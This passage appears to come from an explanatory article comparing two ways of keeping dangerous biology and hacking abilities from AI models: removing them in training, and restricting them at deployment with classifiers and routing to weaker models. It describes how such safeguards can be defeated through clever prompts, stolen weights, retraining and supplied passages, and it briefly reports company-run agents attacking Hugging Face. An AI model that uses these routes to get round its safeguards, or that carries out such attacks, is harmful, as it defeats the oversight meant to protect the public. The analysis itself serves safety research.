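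All three methods require identifying the text that teaches the unwanted ability. This is feasible for many biological facts. The result of a particular experiment on a virus may appear in a few papers and some discussions of them, and a model that reads none of these is unlikely to guess it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. They contrast it with tendencies such as rudeness, which filtering hasn't reliably removed and a model can show without special knowledge.

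Hacking skill doesn't fit neatly into either group. Some of it is knowledge of particular programs, but much of it is the ability to read code and notice where it could go wrong, which programmers also use to fix their own mistakes. A model could learn this from bug reports, textbooks and millions of ordinary software corrections, without reading anything about attacks. Filtering out all of that material would also remove what makes the model useful to programmers.

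Roland and colleagues' success with cybersecurity doesn't settle this. Their cybersecurity text consisted of research papers, and they measured how well the model could predict such papers. A model that predicts them poorly might still find a flaw in a program. They didn't test that, and a model of 800 million parameters probably couldn't have found many flaws anyway. They also warn that it may be impossible by any method to cleanly separate an unwanted ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

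Removing a fact from a model also protects people only until somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions together with short passages that contained the answers, and the models did well. They lacked the knowledge but could still understand and use what they read about biology. This is a weakness for any model that can search the web. But a person who can find the passage could usually have read it without the model, so the model may add little. It would add more if the passage were hard to understand or if the answer had to be assembled from many papers.

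Hacking tasks often supply many of the facts a model needs. When OpenAI's experts told GPT-6 Astra to break into a browser, they gave it the browser's source code. Astra had to find the flaw, but it didn't need to remember any text about that flaw. So removing facts from a model will probably help least with hacking, where the strongest models have come closest to causing serious damage.

Better reasoning might weaken removal in biology too. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks whether removable modules like those in GRAM, Roland and colleagues' method, will still help once models can work out the missing knowledge themselves. That probably depends on the knowledge. A model could reconstruct a chain of reasoning if it knew the starting points, but it couldn't deduce how a particular virus behaves if nobody could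 predict that without an experiment. Removal should therefore last longest for facts that people had to discover in a laboratory.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

The companies with the strongest models mostly leave a dangerous ability in place and control who can use it. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1, the general-use version, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. In September 2026, only certain American organisations could use it, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). OpenAI takes a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

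A developer can restrict a capability by sending risky requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the earlier Fable 5 passed certain risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic said couldn't carry them out. A customer who asked about an ordinary infection might still get a decent answer. As long as requests are sorted correctly, users get roughly Opus 4.8's abilities in the restricted areas and Fable 5's everywhere else. This limits what the service can do without changing Fable 5's own capabilities.

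Passing flagged requests to a weaker model also reduces the harm from false alarms. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it will catch 95 dangerous ones and flag about 100,000 harmless ones. If every flag led to a refusal, many biologists and security engineers would soon look for another supplier. These numbers are invented, but any classifier for rare requests will have this problem unless its false alarm rate is very low.

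### What removal and restriction protect against

Restriction works while the developer controls the computers that run the model and applies the safeguards. If somebody steals the model's parameters, or the developer publishes them, others can run the model without the classifiers and train away its refusals. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* notes that Anthropic describes Fable 5's safeguards as a layer it applies when the model runs, separate from the parameters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that a clever prompt may also get past such safeguards.

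Developers can also relax the restrictions, as OpenAI had done for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Restrictions on the public version of a model offer little protection against the version the company uses internally. A model that lacked the skill couldn't have carried out the attack, with or without restrictions.

Removal therefore protects better than restriction against theft, jailbreaks and a model that misuses its own abilities, provided that the ability is really gone. It protects less well when someone gives the model the missing facts. Restriction can help there, because a classifier can recognise a dangerous request even if the user has attached all the necessary papers. Restriction is also easier to correct. If testers discover a new danger, a developer can quickly update its classifiers, but filtering the relevant text out of the training data means training the model again.

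Developers can use both approaches together. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an ordinary model did, and still answered other questions normally. This is evidence against the worry some people have had that a model which knows nothing about a dangerous subject won't recognise it well enough to refuse. However, the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

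O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. This made the model less able to use dangerous passages it was given. But none of their defences, alone or combined, withstood an attack that both retrained the model and gave it such passages.

### Why companies prefer restriction

Restriction lets a company sell the same model to everyone and charge trusted customers for abilities that the public can't use. Filtering the training data would remove those abilities permanently. For example, a security company that wants to find flaws before criminals do is a valuable customer, but a model that had never learned to find them would be no use to it.

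Anthropic says that training a separate filtered model for each kind of customer would be prohibitively expensive for its largest models. Covering every combination of four sensitive subjects would take 16 models. If each cost $1 billion to train, the total would be $16 billion, compared with $1 billion for one model plus the cost of its classifiers. Filtering is also risky because the company has to choose what to remove before it knows how good the finished model will be. If the filter makes the model slightly worse at chemistry, the company could lose customers to a rival that didn't use one.

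Developers who publish their models have a much stronger reason to remove a capability, because anyone who downloads a model can strip off its restrictions. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for the model it published in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In the same article, Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complains that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much filtering the leading companies do, or how well it works on their largest models.

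Removable modules could change the incentives, because one training run would produce both a public version without virology and a complete version for approved laboratories. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the method a promising way to make published models safer. AE Studio helped invent the method, however, and has an interest in the publicity. Anthropic hasn't used it in any production model and says it isn't sure it ever will.
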